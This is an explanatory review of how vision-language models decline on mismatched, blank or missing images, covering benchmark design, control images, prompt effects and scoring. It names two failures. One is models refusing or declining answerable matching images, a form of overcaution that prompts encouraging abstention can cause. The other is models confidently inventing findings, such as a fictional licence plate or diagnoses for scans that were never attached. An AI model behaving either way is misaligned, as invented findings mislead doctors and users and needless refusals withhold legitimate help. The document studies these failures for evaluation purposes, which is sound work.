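# Abstention by AI Models on Images That Do Not Match the Task

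## What it means to abstain on an image that does not match

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. People use these models to read scans, photographs and documents, but sometimes the model receives the wrong image for the question. A user may attach the wrong file, a hospital system may send another patient's scan, or an upload may fail and leave a blank frame. Abstention means declining to give the requested answer because the image does not support one.

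A tester might ask a model "Is there consolidation in the left lung?" with four different images: the patient's own chest X-ray, another patient's chest X-ray, a photograph of a dog, and an all-black frame. Consolidation is a patch of lung in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. It looks white on an X-ray and often means pneumonia. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the image in this way. The patient's own X-ray is the matching image. The other three are non-target controls, which a tester includes because they do not contain what the question is about.

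A good reply gives the finding when the image matches the task. If the image is a black frame, a good reply says that it is blank. If it is a photograph of a dog, a good reply says so and explains that a lung can't be judged from it. Ahmed and colleagues also accept a reply that only describes the dog, which seems right because the reader still learns that the model was given the wrong image.

A bare "no" in response to the dog image is harder to classify, because it is literally true. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* when they shuffled images and questions to create mismatches. They removed questions asking whether something is in the image, since these can be answered yes or no for any picture. But the lung question assumes that a left lung is in view, and a doctor who reads "no" will conclude that the lung is clear, so "no" counts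 here as a failure to abstain.

The other patient's X-ray is the hard case because it does show a left lung, and a competent model can read it. If the request gives an adult's age and mentions a pacemaker, but the film shows a small child without one, a good reply points out the conflict and withholds the finding. If the request gives nothing to check against, no radiologist could spot the swap either, so it would be unfair to mark the model down for missing it. Ahmed and colleagues concede that a wrong image of the right kind invalidates the question only if it does not show what the question asks about.

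### Why an ordinary classifier cannot decline

The older tool for this job is a classifier, a network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Let the list be consolidation, effusion (fluid around the lung) and clear lung. For an image $x$ the network computes one raw score per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and a function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

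Softmax probabilities always add up to one. If the three logits for the dog image are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, and dividing each by the total gives 73%, 16% and 11%. The network therefore labels the dog image as consolidation. Lowering all three logits by the same amount would not help, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Logits of −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9 give exactly the same percentages. The network could detect almost no sign of any class and still report 73% for consolidation.

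Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, made the general point that probabilities which must add up to one leave no room for an unknown class. Dalitz argued that adding a fourth class named "unknown" does not solve this, because nobody knows the distribution of everything that is not a chest X-ray, and the training data cannot supply it.

What engineers can do is put a threshold on the result. The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the winning class,

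$$s(x) = \max_k p(k \mid x),$$

and the system answers only if $s(x)$ exceeds some threshold $\delta$. Otherwise it rejects the input, perhaps by passing it to a person. This is the reject option. With $\delta = 0.8$ the system rejects the dog at 0.73. It also rejects a genuine X-ray that scores 0.78, and if the system would have read that X-ray correctly, this is a false abstention.

The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. In the 1970 version, which Dalitz sets out, Chow's rule rejects $x$ when

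$$P(k \mid x) < 1 - t \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

This rule is the same as the threshold above with $\delta = 1 - t$, except in the borderline case. If the probabilities are the true ones, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. The best $t$ depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error.

Both of Chow's assumptions fail for the dog image. The probabilities are a network's estimates, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn that the rule is not appropriate for estimated scores. Chow also assumed that the list of classes was complete, which leaves ambiguity as the only reason to reject. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore separate ambiguity rejection, for a case that the model cannot reliably decide, from novelty rejection, for an input too different from the training data. A faint shadow that might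 be consolidation or effusion calls for ambiguity rejection, and the dog calls for novelty rejection. The maximum softmax probability is a single number that has to serve for both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to all uncertainty-based detectors because these methods conflate uncertainty with novelty.

Even so, the threshold works better than one might expect. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top choice an average probability of 91%, which is absurdly high for an image with no digit in it. But when one real digit and one noise image were picked at random, the real digit had the higher score about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This ability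 to rank the right inputs above the wrong ones is called discrimination, and a system can have plenty of it even when its probabilities make no sense as measures of confidence.

### Declining in words

A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes to choose from, so when shown the dog, it can write that it sees a dog. Whether it does so may depend on the wording of the request. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) gave a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, a picture of random lines and asked it to classify the "ECG signal", a trace of the heart's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal. The model answered "normal" and described the characteristic waves of a heartbeat as present and consistent. When the prompt also told it to return "unknown" if the signal did not look like an ECG, the model described a geometric figure with intersecting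 lines and returned "unknown". One picture cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that the first answer did not come from an inability to see the lines.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejectors that filter inputs before the predictor, rejectors that work from the predictor's output, and rejectors that form one model with the predictor. A vision-language model that declines in words belongs to the last type, so an outsider cannot separate the rejector's effects from the predictor's. If the model reports consolidation in the dog, a tester cannot tell from the reply alone whether it missed the mismatch or detected it and answered anyway. The second possibility concerns willingness to abstain, meaning how little evidence of a mismatch it takes for the model to decline.

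Some systems still use a score threshold to decide when to abstain. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) use a separate, frozen network to measure how well the image fits the question, and their system refuses when the fit is poor, whatever the vision-language model would have answered. They do not rely on the model's confidence in its answer, because such confidence "is not evidence that the image supports the question". Abstention can therefore now mean either a behaviour that testers observe in replies or a decision that engineers make with a score and a cut-off.

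### The two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Much of the literature on mismatched inputs is about what is called out-of-distribution detection, a term that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits to Hendrycks and Gimpel. The term has two senses. An input can be out-of-distribution because it is unlike the training data, which is the definition *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still gives. It can also be out-of-distribution because it falls outside the task, so that none of the available answers applies to it.

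An image can differ from the training data and still match the task. For example, an X-ray from a machine that no training hospital owned is unlike the training data, but the question about the lungs still has an answer. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calls such inputs "in-task" but not "in-distribution". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, also treats the two problems separately. A classifier should recognise an invoice from an unfamiliar archive as an invoice, but it should abstain on a page that fits none of its categories.

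The dog is the opposite case. A general-purpose vision-language model has very likely seen far more dogs than chest X-rays in training, so by the first definition the dog is the more familiar input, even though it is the picture on which the model should decline.

The first sense is also hard to apply in practice because testers usually do not know what a model has seen. Wang and Nalisnick mark the standard test images as "unknown but very likely" to have appeared in the training of vision-language models. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) adds that training has several stages with different data, so an input can be unfamiliar at one stage but familiar at another. *OODBench* (2026) presents a set of test images for these models and tries to measure how many of those images they have seen. It compares images with the training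 corpora of open models and concludes, at 95% confidence, that at least 90% of such models have an overlap of no more than 5%. For closed models, it has to rely on indirect evidence.

Researchers now mostly use the second sense. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how this happened with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a piece of text. CLIP was trained on so much data that being unlike the training data no longer identifies the inputs that matter, so researchers came to define a mismatched image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user named. Wang and Nalisnick apply the same idea to models that reply in text: the prompt sets the scope, and the model should reject anything outside it. Anyone can check whether an image is outside the scope by comparing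 it with the prompt, without access to the training data.

The drawback is that someone has to decide the question's scope. This is easy for the picture of the dog. The other patient's X-ray is the right class of image but the wrong individual picture, so a definition based on classes does not cover it. Calling the dog picture "out-of-domain" therefore means only that it is visibly a different kind of image, and implies nothing about what the model saw in training.

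### What counts as abstention

A model can also decline because a rule forbids the request. "I am not able to interpret medical images" is a policy refusal, and a model that follows such a rule will give this reply to the patient's own X-ray as readily as to a photo of a dog. Supplying the matching image therefore helps distinguish abstention from a policy refusal, since only the policy refusal should persist. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, make the same distinction for text-only models. They define abstention as refraining when a query "cannot be reliably resolved" and study safety refusals as a separate behaviour.

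In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they had never attached, 200 times for each question. Their chart has a single category, "No diagnosis found", for replies in which the model noticed the missing image, refusals on safety grounds and empty replies. This grouping doesn't interfere with their aim of seeing which diseases the model invents, but it makes it impossible to work out an abstention rate from that category.

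A hedged answer such as "There may be a faint opacity in the left lower lobe, but please consult a radiologist" is still an answer, because it expresses doubt about the finding but not about the image. Sent in response to the dog, it misleads the reader about what the model was looking at just as much as an unhedged answer would. Researchers differ on how to score such replies. Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for an answer that describes visual content that is not there without expressing any uncertainty, so a hedged reply falls outside their definition. Ahmed and colleagues count any assertion of the absent subject as a mirage, so the hedged reply would probably still fail under their rule.

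A wrong answer is also different from a failure to abstain. If the patient's own X-ray shows consolidation and the model reports a clear lung, the model has misread an image that did support an answer. A model that replies "yes" to the black frame may be right about the patient, but it should still have declined because the image does not support an answer. Models can often guess correctly without the image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

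### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If a model answers the lung question for 100 patients, each with the correct X-ray, and gets 80 right, its accuracy is 80%.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, over a given set of inputs. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 70%. If 45 of the first group and 35 of the second are right, the model is well calibrated on these inputs. Had it claimed 99% confidence on all 100 answers, it would be overconfident by 19 percentage points, because its accuracy would still be 80%. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (Jung and Chang, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model claimed 80% on all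 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence could not be used to identify the 20 wrong answers.

All of these figures come from matching images. If the tester sent the model 100 photographs of dogs, the model could decline every time or report consolidation in every dog at 90% confidence. The accuracy and calibration measured on the 100 patients would be the same in either case.

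## Choosing the control images

To tell those two models apart, a tester has to add images that do not support an answer. Detecting a black frame requires no knowledge of lungs, but detecting another patient's X-ray may require a careful reading of the film. A good score therefore means different things depending on which controls the tester chose.

### From a missing image to a missing answer

The simplest control is to send no image. Asadi and colleagues collected the invented diagnoses this way. A model that reports a missing image has detected only that no image was attached, which the surrounding software could have checked. An empty reply is poor evidence that the model detected even this. In a preliminary study by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5.5 returned no text for 79% of the questions sent without an image and for 38% of those sent with one.

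A blank control, which can be a black frame or noise, tests whether the model detects that the image has no content, which doesn't require understanding the question. Miah and colleagues screen for blanks using a few statistics on how grey values vary across the image. Their screen caught all 4,751 black frames in their collection but also mistakenly flagged 120 real images, mostly with very low contrast. They also suggest replacing missing images with black frames so that one screen catches both. The two conditions still differ for the vision-language model, because a black frame is an image it can describe.

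A model that learns to decline when the image is blank can still answer when the image is real but unrelated to the question. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on only matching images and blanks. It no longer produced any mirages on the blanks, but it treated 92% of the unrelated real images as if they were the evidence asked about.

An out-of-domain control, such as the dog, requires the model to compare the picture with the question, but only roughly. The model just has to associate questions about lungs with X-rays, so passing does not show that it would detect an X-ray from the wrong patient. Testers should also check that the control is a different kind of image. Miah and colleagues draw these controls at random from a different source collection, but two of their ten collections consist largely of chest X-rays, so a question about one chest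 X-ray could be paired with another as its supposedly easy control.

An in-domain control, such as the other patient's X-ray, is the right kind of image, so only its details can reveal the mismatch. On one of the chest X-ray collections, the score that Miah and colleagues use to detect mismatches ranked the matching film above an in-domain control 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. A model that declines on in-domain controls has passed a demanding test, but only if it also answers on the matching films. Otherwise, it may be declining on any X-ray.

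Finally, a tester can keep the matching image and remove the correct answer from the options. Suppose the X-ray shows an effusion and the options are "consolidation" and "clear lung". The model has to read the X-ray well enough to reject both, instead of picking the one that seems less wrong. Because the image matches the task, it is not strictly a non-target control, and a model that passes may still miss a mismatched image. Failure may also result from misreading the X-ray rather than from unwillingness to abstain.

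These controls are ordered roughly by how much a model must understand to see the problem, from least to most, but models do not always fail more often on the later ones. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages on 74% of blank frames, 38% of in-domain controls and 24% of out-of-domain controls.

### One question, four images

Miah and colleagues use the same four-image design as Ahmed and colleagues. Both teams take a question and its matching image from an existing collection and add three controls: an all-black frame of the same size, a different image from the same collection, and an image from another collection. If a question came with several images, Ahmed and colleagues black out all of them for the all-black control.

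Miah and colleagues did this for 4,751 questions, which gives 19,004 records. The questions come from ten collections, which the researchers call domains. Five are medical or biological, covering X-rays, pathology slides, microscope images and exam questions. The others cover scanned documents, infographics, text in photographs, university-level problems and videos. The team trained their detector on 100 questions from each domain and tested it on the rest, which make up 15,004 records.

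Ahmed and colleagues use the same ten domains and call each question with its four versions a group. They trained on 3,000 groups, used another 500 during development and held out 1,000 (4,000 rows) for the final test. They had already seen 712 of the held-out groups, or images from them, in earlier work on the benchmark, so they also report results on the other 288 alone.

Both teams hold the question fixed because its wording can reveal whether the model should decline. If a test asked sensible questions about matching images and strange ones about the controls, a model could decline whenever a question sounded strange, without looking at the picture. In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in their own benchmark, which uses different questions for its answerable and unanswerable cases. They sent unanswerable questions to 18 models without the images, and the models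 declined between 4% and 92% of the time. The researchers suspect that some questions contain telltale wording or that some models are cautious by habit. These rates can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, because declining is the right response to any question about a missing image. Using the same wording in all four versions prevents a model from identifying the version from the question alone.

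In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify birds from photographs and found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could raise the abstention rate from 3% to 23%. If a tester used one phrasing for the matching images and another for the controls, the phrasing alone could produce a gap of 20 percentage points.

### When a control shows what the question asks about

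A weakness of the four-image design is that an in-domain control may happen to support an answer, as the other patient's X-ray does when nothing in the request conflicts with it.

Miah and colleagues check for exact duplicates so that a matching image is not reused as its own control. For domains with one image per question they compare MD5 hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, and for the rest they compare index numbers. These checks would not catch a different X-ray with the same finding. They admit that they cannot rule out such overlap, and they describe the ambiguity as deliberate because it makes the in-domain condition hard. That defence is not convincing. A control can be hard because the mismatch is subtle or because there is no relevant mismatch, and only a subtle mismatch reveals anything about the model. Either could explain the chance-level result on chest X-rays.

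Ahmed and colleagues go further by grouping questions that share an image or have identical wording into 3,141 clusters and taking each control image from a different cluster than its question. They also keep each cluster entirely in the training, development or test set, so no test image or question appears in training.

Ahmed and colleagues then audited the 3,000 training groups for overlap. Each in-domain control image came from another question, so they compared that question and its answer with the ones the image was now paired with. Excluding yes/no answers and bare option letters, the two answers overlapped in 11 pairs. In 2 of those pairs, both about findings on chest X-rays, the questions or the images were also nearly identical. The researchers count these 2 of 3,000 as plausible violations.

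The true number is probably higher, because the audit compares words and image fingerprints, but nobody looked at what each control shows. For example, a control film might come from a question about the size of the heart. That question has nothing in common with one about consolidation in the left lung, so the pair passes the audit even though the film shows the left lung clearly. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses images that answer the question when the wording differs. They also did not run the audit on the held-out test.

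The problem may be larger in a second benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues built four-image groups from MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and applied five automatic validity rules to each question and its controls. Only 1,028 of the 1,396 groups passed. Their trained model produced mirages on 19.6% of the in-domain controls in the full set and 14.6% of those in the groups that passed. The excluded questions may also have been harder, so doubtful controls may not explain the whole difference.

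Disagreement between annotators is limited evidence about whether the controls were valid, because the annotators were judging the replies. Two annotators labelled 420 replies, 140 for each kind of control. They disagreed on 46 replies for in-domain controls and only 13 for blank controls, a difference Ahmed and colleagues mention alongside the overlap audit. But they also disagreed on 40 replies for out-of-domain controls, where overlap should be rare. Most of their disputes were over whether a reply described the image or treated it as the evidence the question asked about. A direct check of validity would show people only the question and the image, and ask whether the image supports an answer.

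### Other ways to build the test

Miyai and colleagues cover more than mismatched images. Their benchmark, MM-UPD, starts from an existing set of multiple-choice questions called MMBench. They first removed questions that a text-only version of GPT-4 could answer without the picture, then made three kinds of unsolvable question:

- In 820 questions the correct option is missing. The researchers dropped questions that had only two options to begin with, since removing one would have left no choice.
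- In 919 questions the options belong to a different question altogether.
- In 356 questions the image belongs to a different question.

People then checked each kind by hand and removed the cases that were answerable. Each unsolvable question has a solvable original for comparison. Where only the image changes, the question keeps the same wording, as in the four-image design.

The questions with unrelated options are the least useful for studying images. If the question is about the colour of a car and the options are all countries, a model can detect the mismatch from the text alone. The missing-option questions do require the image, though the right response is "none of the above". Miyai and colleagues also accept the name of the option they removed.

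*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the checks that clinicians make before attempting a diagnosis, such as whether a scan shows the right body part and is the right way up. Each task gives the model a grid of four or nine images, and the model has to find the one that does not belong or report that they all belong. The 1,880 tasks fall into five tiers, which include flipped images, the wrong type of scan, the wrong anatomy and, in the last tier, gross disease. Gross disease fits poorly with the rest, because a scan that shows severe illness is still a valid scan.

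In 705 of the tasks, all the images belong together. Khan and colleagues call these "negative controls", which is confusing here because the model should not raise an alarm on them, so they serve as the matching images. Because the model is also instructed to look for an outlier, MedObvious measures whether it can find a mismatch when asked to, not whether it will mention one unprompted when the user only wants a diagnosis. The mismatches are not always obvious either, since a human expert scored 88.4% overall.

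### Unusual images that should still get an answer

A model could pass every control described so far by declining whenever anything looks unusual. The crudest version of this is easy to catch. When Miah and colleagues told models to classify each image before answering, Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, labelled nearly every image as unrelated. It wrongly accepted an unsuitable image in only 8.9% of all records, about half GPT-5.4's 17.7%, but its classifications were right less than half the time because it also rejected the matching images.

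Ordinary matching images will not expose a model that answers on typical images but declines on odd ones. A radiologist would soon stop using a system that rejected every film with a tilted patient or a stray cable. The test therefore needs some images that are unusual but still support an answer, so that declining on them lowers the model's score.

Zhu and colleagues built MMOOC, a set of more than 41,000 image-question pairs, around this concern. Its unanswerable questions fall into five categories: unclear pictures or questions, false premises, uncertain spatial or physical relations, unreadable symbols or missing clues, and missing background knowledge. False-premise questions, such as asking what the dog is holding when there is no dog, come closest to a non-target control. In many of the other cases, the image shows the subject without the detail needed to answer, as with a sign too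 blurry to read.

In three more categories, the question contains something misleading, but the model should still give an answer. The question may include a false statement that does not affect the answer, such as calling a photograph a Picasso painting and then asking what is in the centre. It may have two parts, only one of which the model can answer from the image. Or it may describe the wrong scene, such as a formal dinner when the picture shows a beach, and then ask about an object that is still visible.

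A wrong-scene image may show what the user asks about, but answering from it can still be harmful. If someone asks what is on the table "at this dinner" and the picture shows a table on a beach, the helpful reply names the object and perhaps mentions the beach. If someone asks about an adult's left lung and the X-ray shows a child's, the lung is just as visible, but a finding from that X-ray could lead a doctor to treat the wrong person. Before labelling a case as answerable, the tester has to decide whether the user wants to know about the picture or about the patient.

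To check their labels, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o, o1 and o3 judge independently whether each question was answerable. They kept only the cases on which all three agreed, which people then reviewed. All three are also among the 18 models the benchmark evaluates, so this filter may favour them. It will also have removed many borderline cases, where a model's threshold for declining matters most.

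In the three answerable categories, the unusual part is mostly the question, but unusual images matter too and need the same care. When Ahmed and colleagues progressively blurred matching images, the share that one of their trained models declined to answer rose from 22% to 75%. That could be excessive caution or good judgement, depending on whether a person could still have read the blurred images.

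### A worked example with ravens and crows

Suppose a wildlife project wants to test a model with the question "Is this bird a common raven, an American crow or a fish crow?" The tester could ask this question about each of the following images.

| Kind of image | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image | A raven in flight, with its wedge-shaped tail in view | Common raven |
| Unusual matching image | A raven at dusk on a trail camera, tail shape still visible | Common raven |
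| Right group, but not enough detail | A perched crow that could be an American crow or a fish crow | One of the two crows; its call would help |
| In-domain control | A hooded crow, which has a grey body | None of the three |
| Out-of-domain control | A black umbrella on a lawn | There is no bird |
| Blank control | An all-black frame of the same size | The image is blank |
| Missing image | No file | No image arrived |

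The hooded crow works as a control only because the question lists three species and the hooded crow is not one of them. If the question were "What species is this?", the image would match the task and have a correct answer. When a task has a fixed list, an image of a near relative from outside the list is also an example of a question whose correct option is missing.

An expert must be able to rule out the near relative from the photograph alone. A carrion crow, the all-black European species, would be a bad choice because it looks so much like an American crow. If a model answered "American crow", a good birdwatcher who didn't know where the photograph was taken might make the same mistake.

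For the perched crow, the tester can use the method of Lawrence and colleagues. They searched iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify wildlife, for bird photographs that the volunteers could identify to genus but not to species. They kept those where commenters gave a reason, such as a poor view or the need to hear the bird. They collected 3,253 of these unanswerable photographs, alongside 31,885 answerable ones. Every picture contains a bird, so the tester needs another source for the umbrella and the blank frame.

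The dusk photograph helps detect a model that declines any poor picture. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, found that models' accuracy fell by 9.6 to 26.6 percentage points from clean photographs to images taken in the field. The tester should therefore expect more wrong answers on these images and count those answers separately from false abstentions.

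Before the tester runs any model, two people who know these birds should look at each photograph with the question and write down what a good reply would be. The tester can drop the photographs they disagree on, or keep them as a separate group of borderline cases. Several frames of the same bird should count as one source. Comparing file hashes will not find these frames, because even two shots taken a second apart have different hashes.

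## Asking the model and judging its reply

After choosing the images, the tester has to write the prompt and decide which replies count as abstention. Either choice can change the measured abstention rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same model and images.

### Five ways to put the question

When the lung question is paired with the photograph of a dog, the bare question "Is there consolidation in the left lung?" leaves the model free to write anything, including that it sees a dog. If the prompt adds a list of options ("consolidation", "effusion", "clear lung"), none of them is correct, and if it also demands a single letter, the model can abstain only by disobeying. Adding "none of these" lets the model abstain without disobeying, but also hints that the other options may be wrong. A tester can also tell the model that it may decline, or ask whether the picture is a chest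 X-ray before asking about the lung. Asking about the picture first, like MedObvious, tests only whether the model can detect a mismatch when asked.

Standard test prompts tend to require an answer. Asadi and colleagues told the models "You MUST select exactly one answer" for five of their six benchmarks, and they kept this wording when they removed the images. Those runs can measure accuracy, but a model that followed the instructions could not abstain.

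Ahmed and colleagues compared several prompts on one model, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 500 questions with four images each. With no added instruction the model produced mirages on 44.7% of the controls. When they told it to answer directly, give only the option letter where there were options, and not explain, the rate doubled to 89.9%. They also tried two prompts that encourage abstention, and these had a cost on the matching images:

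| Added to the question | Mirages on controls | Matching images declined | Matching images answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| An instruction to abstain when appropriate | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| A question about whether the image fits, answered first | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |

The last prompt almost solved the problem on the controls, but it also made the model decline most of the matching images, which it should have answered. Its accuracy on the matching images it still answered rose from about 56% with no instruction to 66% and then 85%, which suggests that the extra declines were mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

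### Offering "unknown" as a label

Wang and Nalisnick tested how models respond when "unknown" is added to a fixed list of labels. They gave six models a picture of a cat obscured by noise and asked for one of ten classes, such as "dog", "cat" and "truck". Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model from Meta, answered "dog". The larger Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini replied that none of the classes applied, although the list did not offer that choice. When the prompt added that a model could return "unknown" for an ambiguous image, all six returned "unknown".

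The noisy cat is a degraded image that still matches the task, so they also ran a test with controls that did not match. Of 3,000 photographs, 1,800 showed something on the list and the other 1,200 were controls, which they instructed the models to label "unknown". The three best models rejected about 97% to 99% of the controls, and the three weakest rejected 72% to 78%. The models rarely rejected photographs that did belong to a listed class. GPT-4o-mini's figures, for example, imply that it rejected only about 2% of them.

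These results come from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. When Wang and Nalisnick allowed only the label, the share of controls that Qwen 2 7B rejected fell from 76% to 22%, and Llama's fell from 72% to 49%, even though both models could still answer "unknown". When they asked for a caption first, both models rejected about 90%. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97% under every prompt. Wang and Nalisnick infer that the two weaker models have to describe the picture before they can act on the mismatch. This also makes the direct-answer result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B harder to interpret, because that prompt removed the explanation and, on multiple-choice questions, also left no letter for declining.

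The approach worked less well on medical traces. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 real ECGs with 500 drawings of random lines and asked for "normal", "abnormal" or "unknown". GPT-4o-mini rejected every drawing, but drawings made up only 36% of the images it rejected, compared with 33% if it had answered "unknown" to everything. This implies that it also rejected nearly 890 of the real ECGs. Qwen 2.5 72B did only slightly better, while the older and much smaller Qwen 2 7B rejected almost all the drawings and almost no real ECGs.

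The prompt told models to return "unknown" if the signal did not look like an ECG or if they could not classify it. A model that recognises an ECG but can't read it therefore follows the instruction by replying "unknown", so GPT-4o-mini's behaviour may not be a plain failure. Separate labels for "not an ECG" and "an ECG, but I can't tell" would have distinguished the two reasons. The test also scores only whether a model rejects the signal, so Qwen 2 7B could have accepted the real traces and misread them all.

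Permission to answer "unknown" hardly helped the models classify galaxies. They had to sort 5,000 telescope images into four shapes and could answer "unknown" for very ambiguous ones. Volunteers had classified the same images, so Wang and Nalisnick knew which ones people disagreed about. The models' accuracy fell as human disagreement rose, but their "unknown" answers removed few of the errors.

To find out why, Wang and Nalisnick asked each model to describe the same image many times and measured how much the descriptions varied. For everyday photographs, more noise produced more varied descriptions, and the images that models rejected had the most varied descriptions. For galaxies, the variety stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed. The models apparently did not detect the ambiguity, so permission to decline was of little use. The published version, *Are Vision Language Models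 Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026), still concludes that prompting gives "near-perfect robustness" in several tests on natural images, but that a lack of specialised knowledge prevents this on galaxies.

### Asking about an image that never arrived

The hardest test of a bare question is to send it with no image at all. Asadi and colleagues did this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions they wrote, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They added an instruction, "Answer based on the image," only to questions that could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

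The models were the leading ones of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas.

Asadi and colleagues then repeated the test with the kind of instruction testers often use to improve accuracy: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most of the models now produced mirages more often, 90% to 100% of the time. Writing "Number of attachments: 1" before the question also raised the rates sharply. Models detected missing images more often on the companies' own chat websites than through the programming interfaces, but the attachment line largely removed that advantage. A rate measured through one route may therefore not hold for the other.

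Ahmed and colleagues tried the same "visual evidence" instruction on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and got the opposite result, with mirages falling from 44.7% to 31.2%. They say that their experiment neither reproduces nor refutes the earlier finding, which seems right, because they used a much smaller model and sent black frames and wrong images where Asadi and colleagues sent no image. One possible explanation is that the instruction implies that an image exists, which may push a model to invent something when it has received no image, whereas a model that has received a black frame has an image to check. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models both conditions, so an instruction that helps with one kind of control may not help with another.

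Asadi and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1's accuracy when it was and wasn't told that an image was missing. In what they call mirage mode, they gave the model a benchmark question without its image and didn't mention the omission. In guess mode, they told the model that the image had been removed and instructed it to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge". Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, accuracy was higher in mirage mode in 23 subject categories, higher in guess mode in five, and tied in two.

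They conclude that the model works in two different ways, and that in mirage mode it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. That is possible, but the added instruction also asked the model to explain its choice, so the admission that the image is missing is not the only difference between the prompts. In guess mode, the tester has already said that the image is missing and told the model to answer, so a good model should answer. For the study of abstention, the comparison shows that a judge needs to see the prompt as well as the reply, because "Option C" can be an honest guess under one prompt and a mirage under the other.

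### Fifteen wordings of one request

The exact wording of a prompt matters even when its type is fixed. Lawrence and colleagues used three instructions that encouraged abstention increasingly strongly, and wrote 15 versions of each with the same meaning. They gave these to several open models along with their unanswerable photographs, which show a bird but lack the detail needed to identify its species.

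When asked only "What species of bird is in this image?", models rarely abstained. InternVL3's range of 3% to 23% covers about one standard deviation either side of its average, so some wordings could fall outside it. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average from 15% to 67%, but the standard deviation across the 15 wordings also rose, from 7 to 14 percentage points. Telling models that the photograph might be unanswerable did not have this effect, although they could have inferred from it that they should refuse if unsure. Google's Gemma 3 abstained about 1% to 2% of the time whatever the prompt.

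These rates cover only the unanswerable photographs, so they don't show whether Qwen2.5-VL also started refusing clear pictures of robins. If it did, the rise from 15% to 67% would be much less impressive.

Testers should use several wordings of the prompt and report the spread in abstention rates. If one model abstains 15% of the time and another 25%, and each was asked in only one way, the difference may come from the wording of the prompt.

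### Declining for the wrong reason

Lawrence and colleagues also checked whether models that abstained gave the right reason. Each unanswerable photograph had one of three problems: poor image quality, a bad angle or an obstruction, or a choice between two species that can be told apart only by their calls. A second step matched the model's free-form reply to one of these reasons.

The models cited poor image quality far too often. When Qwen2.5-VL abstained on a poor-quality photograph, it gave the right reason every time. When the problem was the angle or an obstruction, it gave the right reason 58% of the time and cited quality the rest of the time. The perfect score on quality is weak evidence that the model can recognize poor quality, since a model that always cited quality would get the same score. Almost no model ever cited a need to hear the bird.

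The type of problem in the photograph also made little difference to how often models abstained. The model that abstained most often did so on 28% of the poor-quality photographs, 29% of those with a bad angle or obstruction, and 28% of those that needed a call. Some of these abstentions may reflect general caution, which is correct here only because every photograph in the set is unanswerable.

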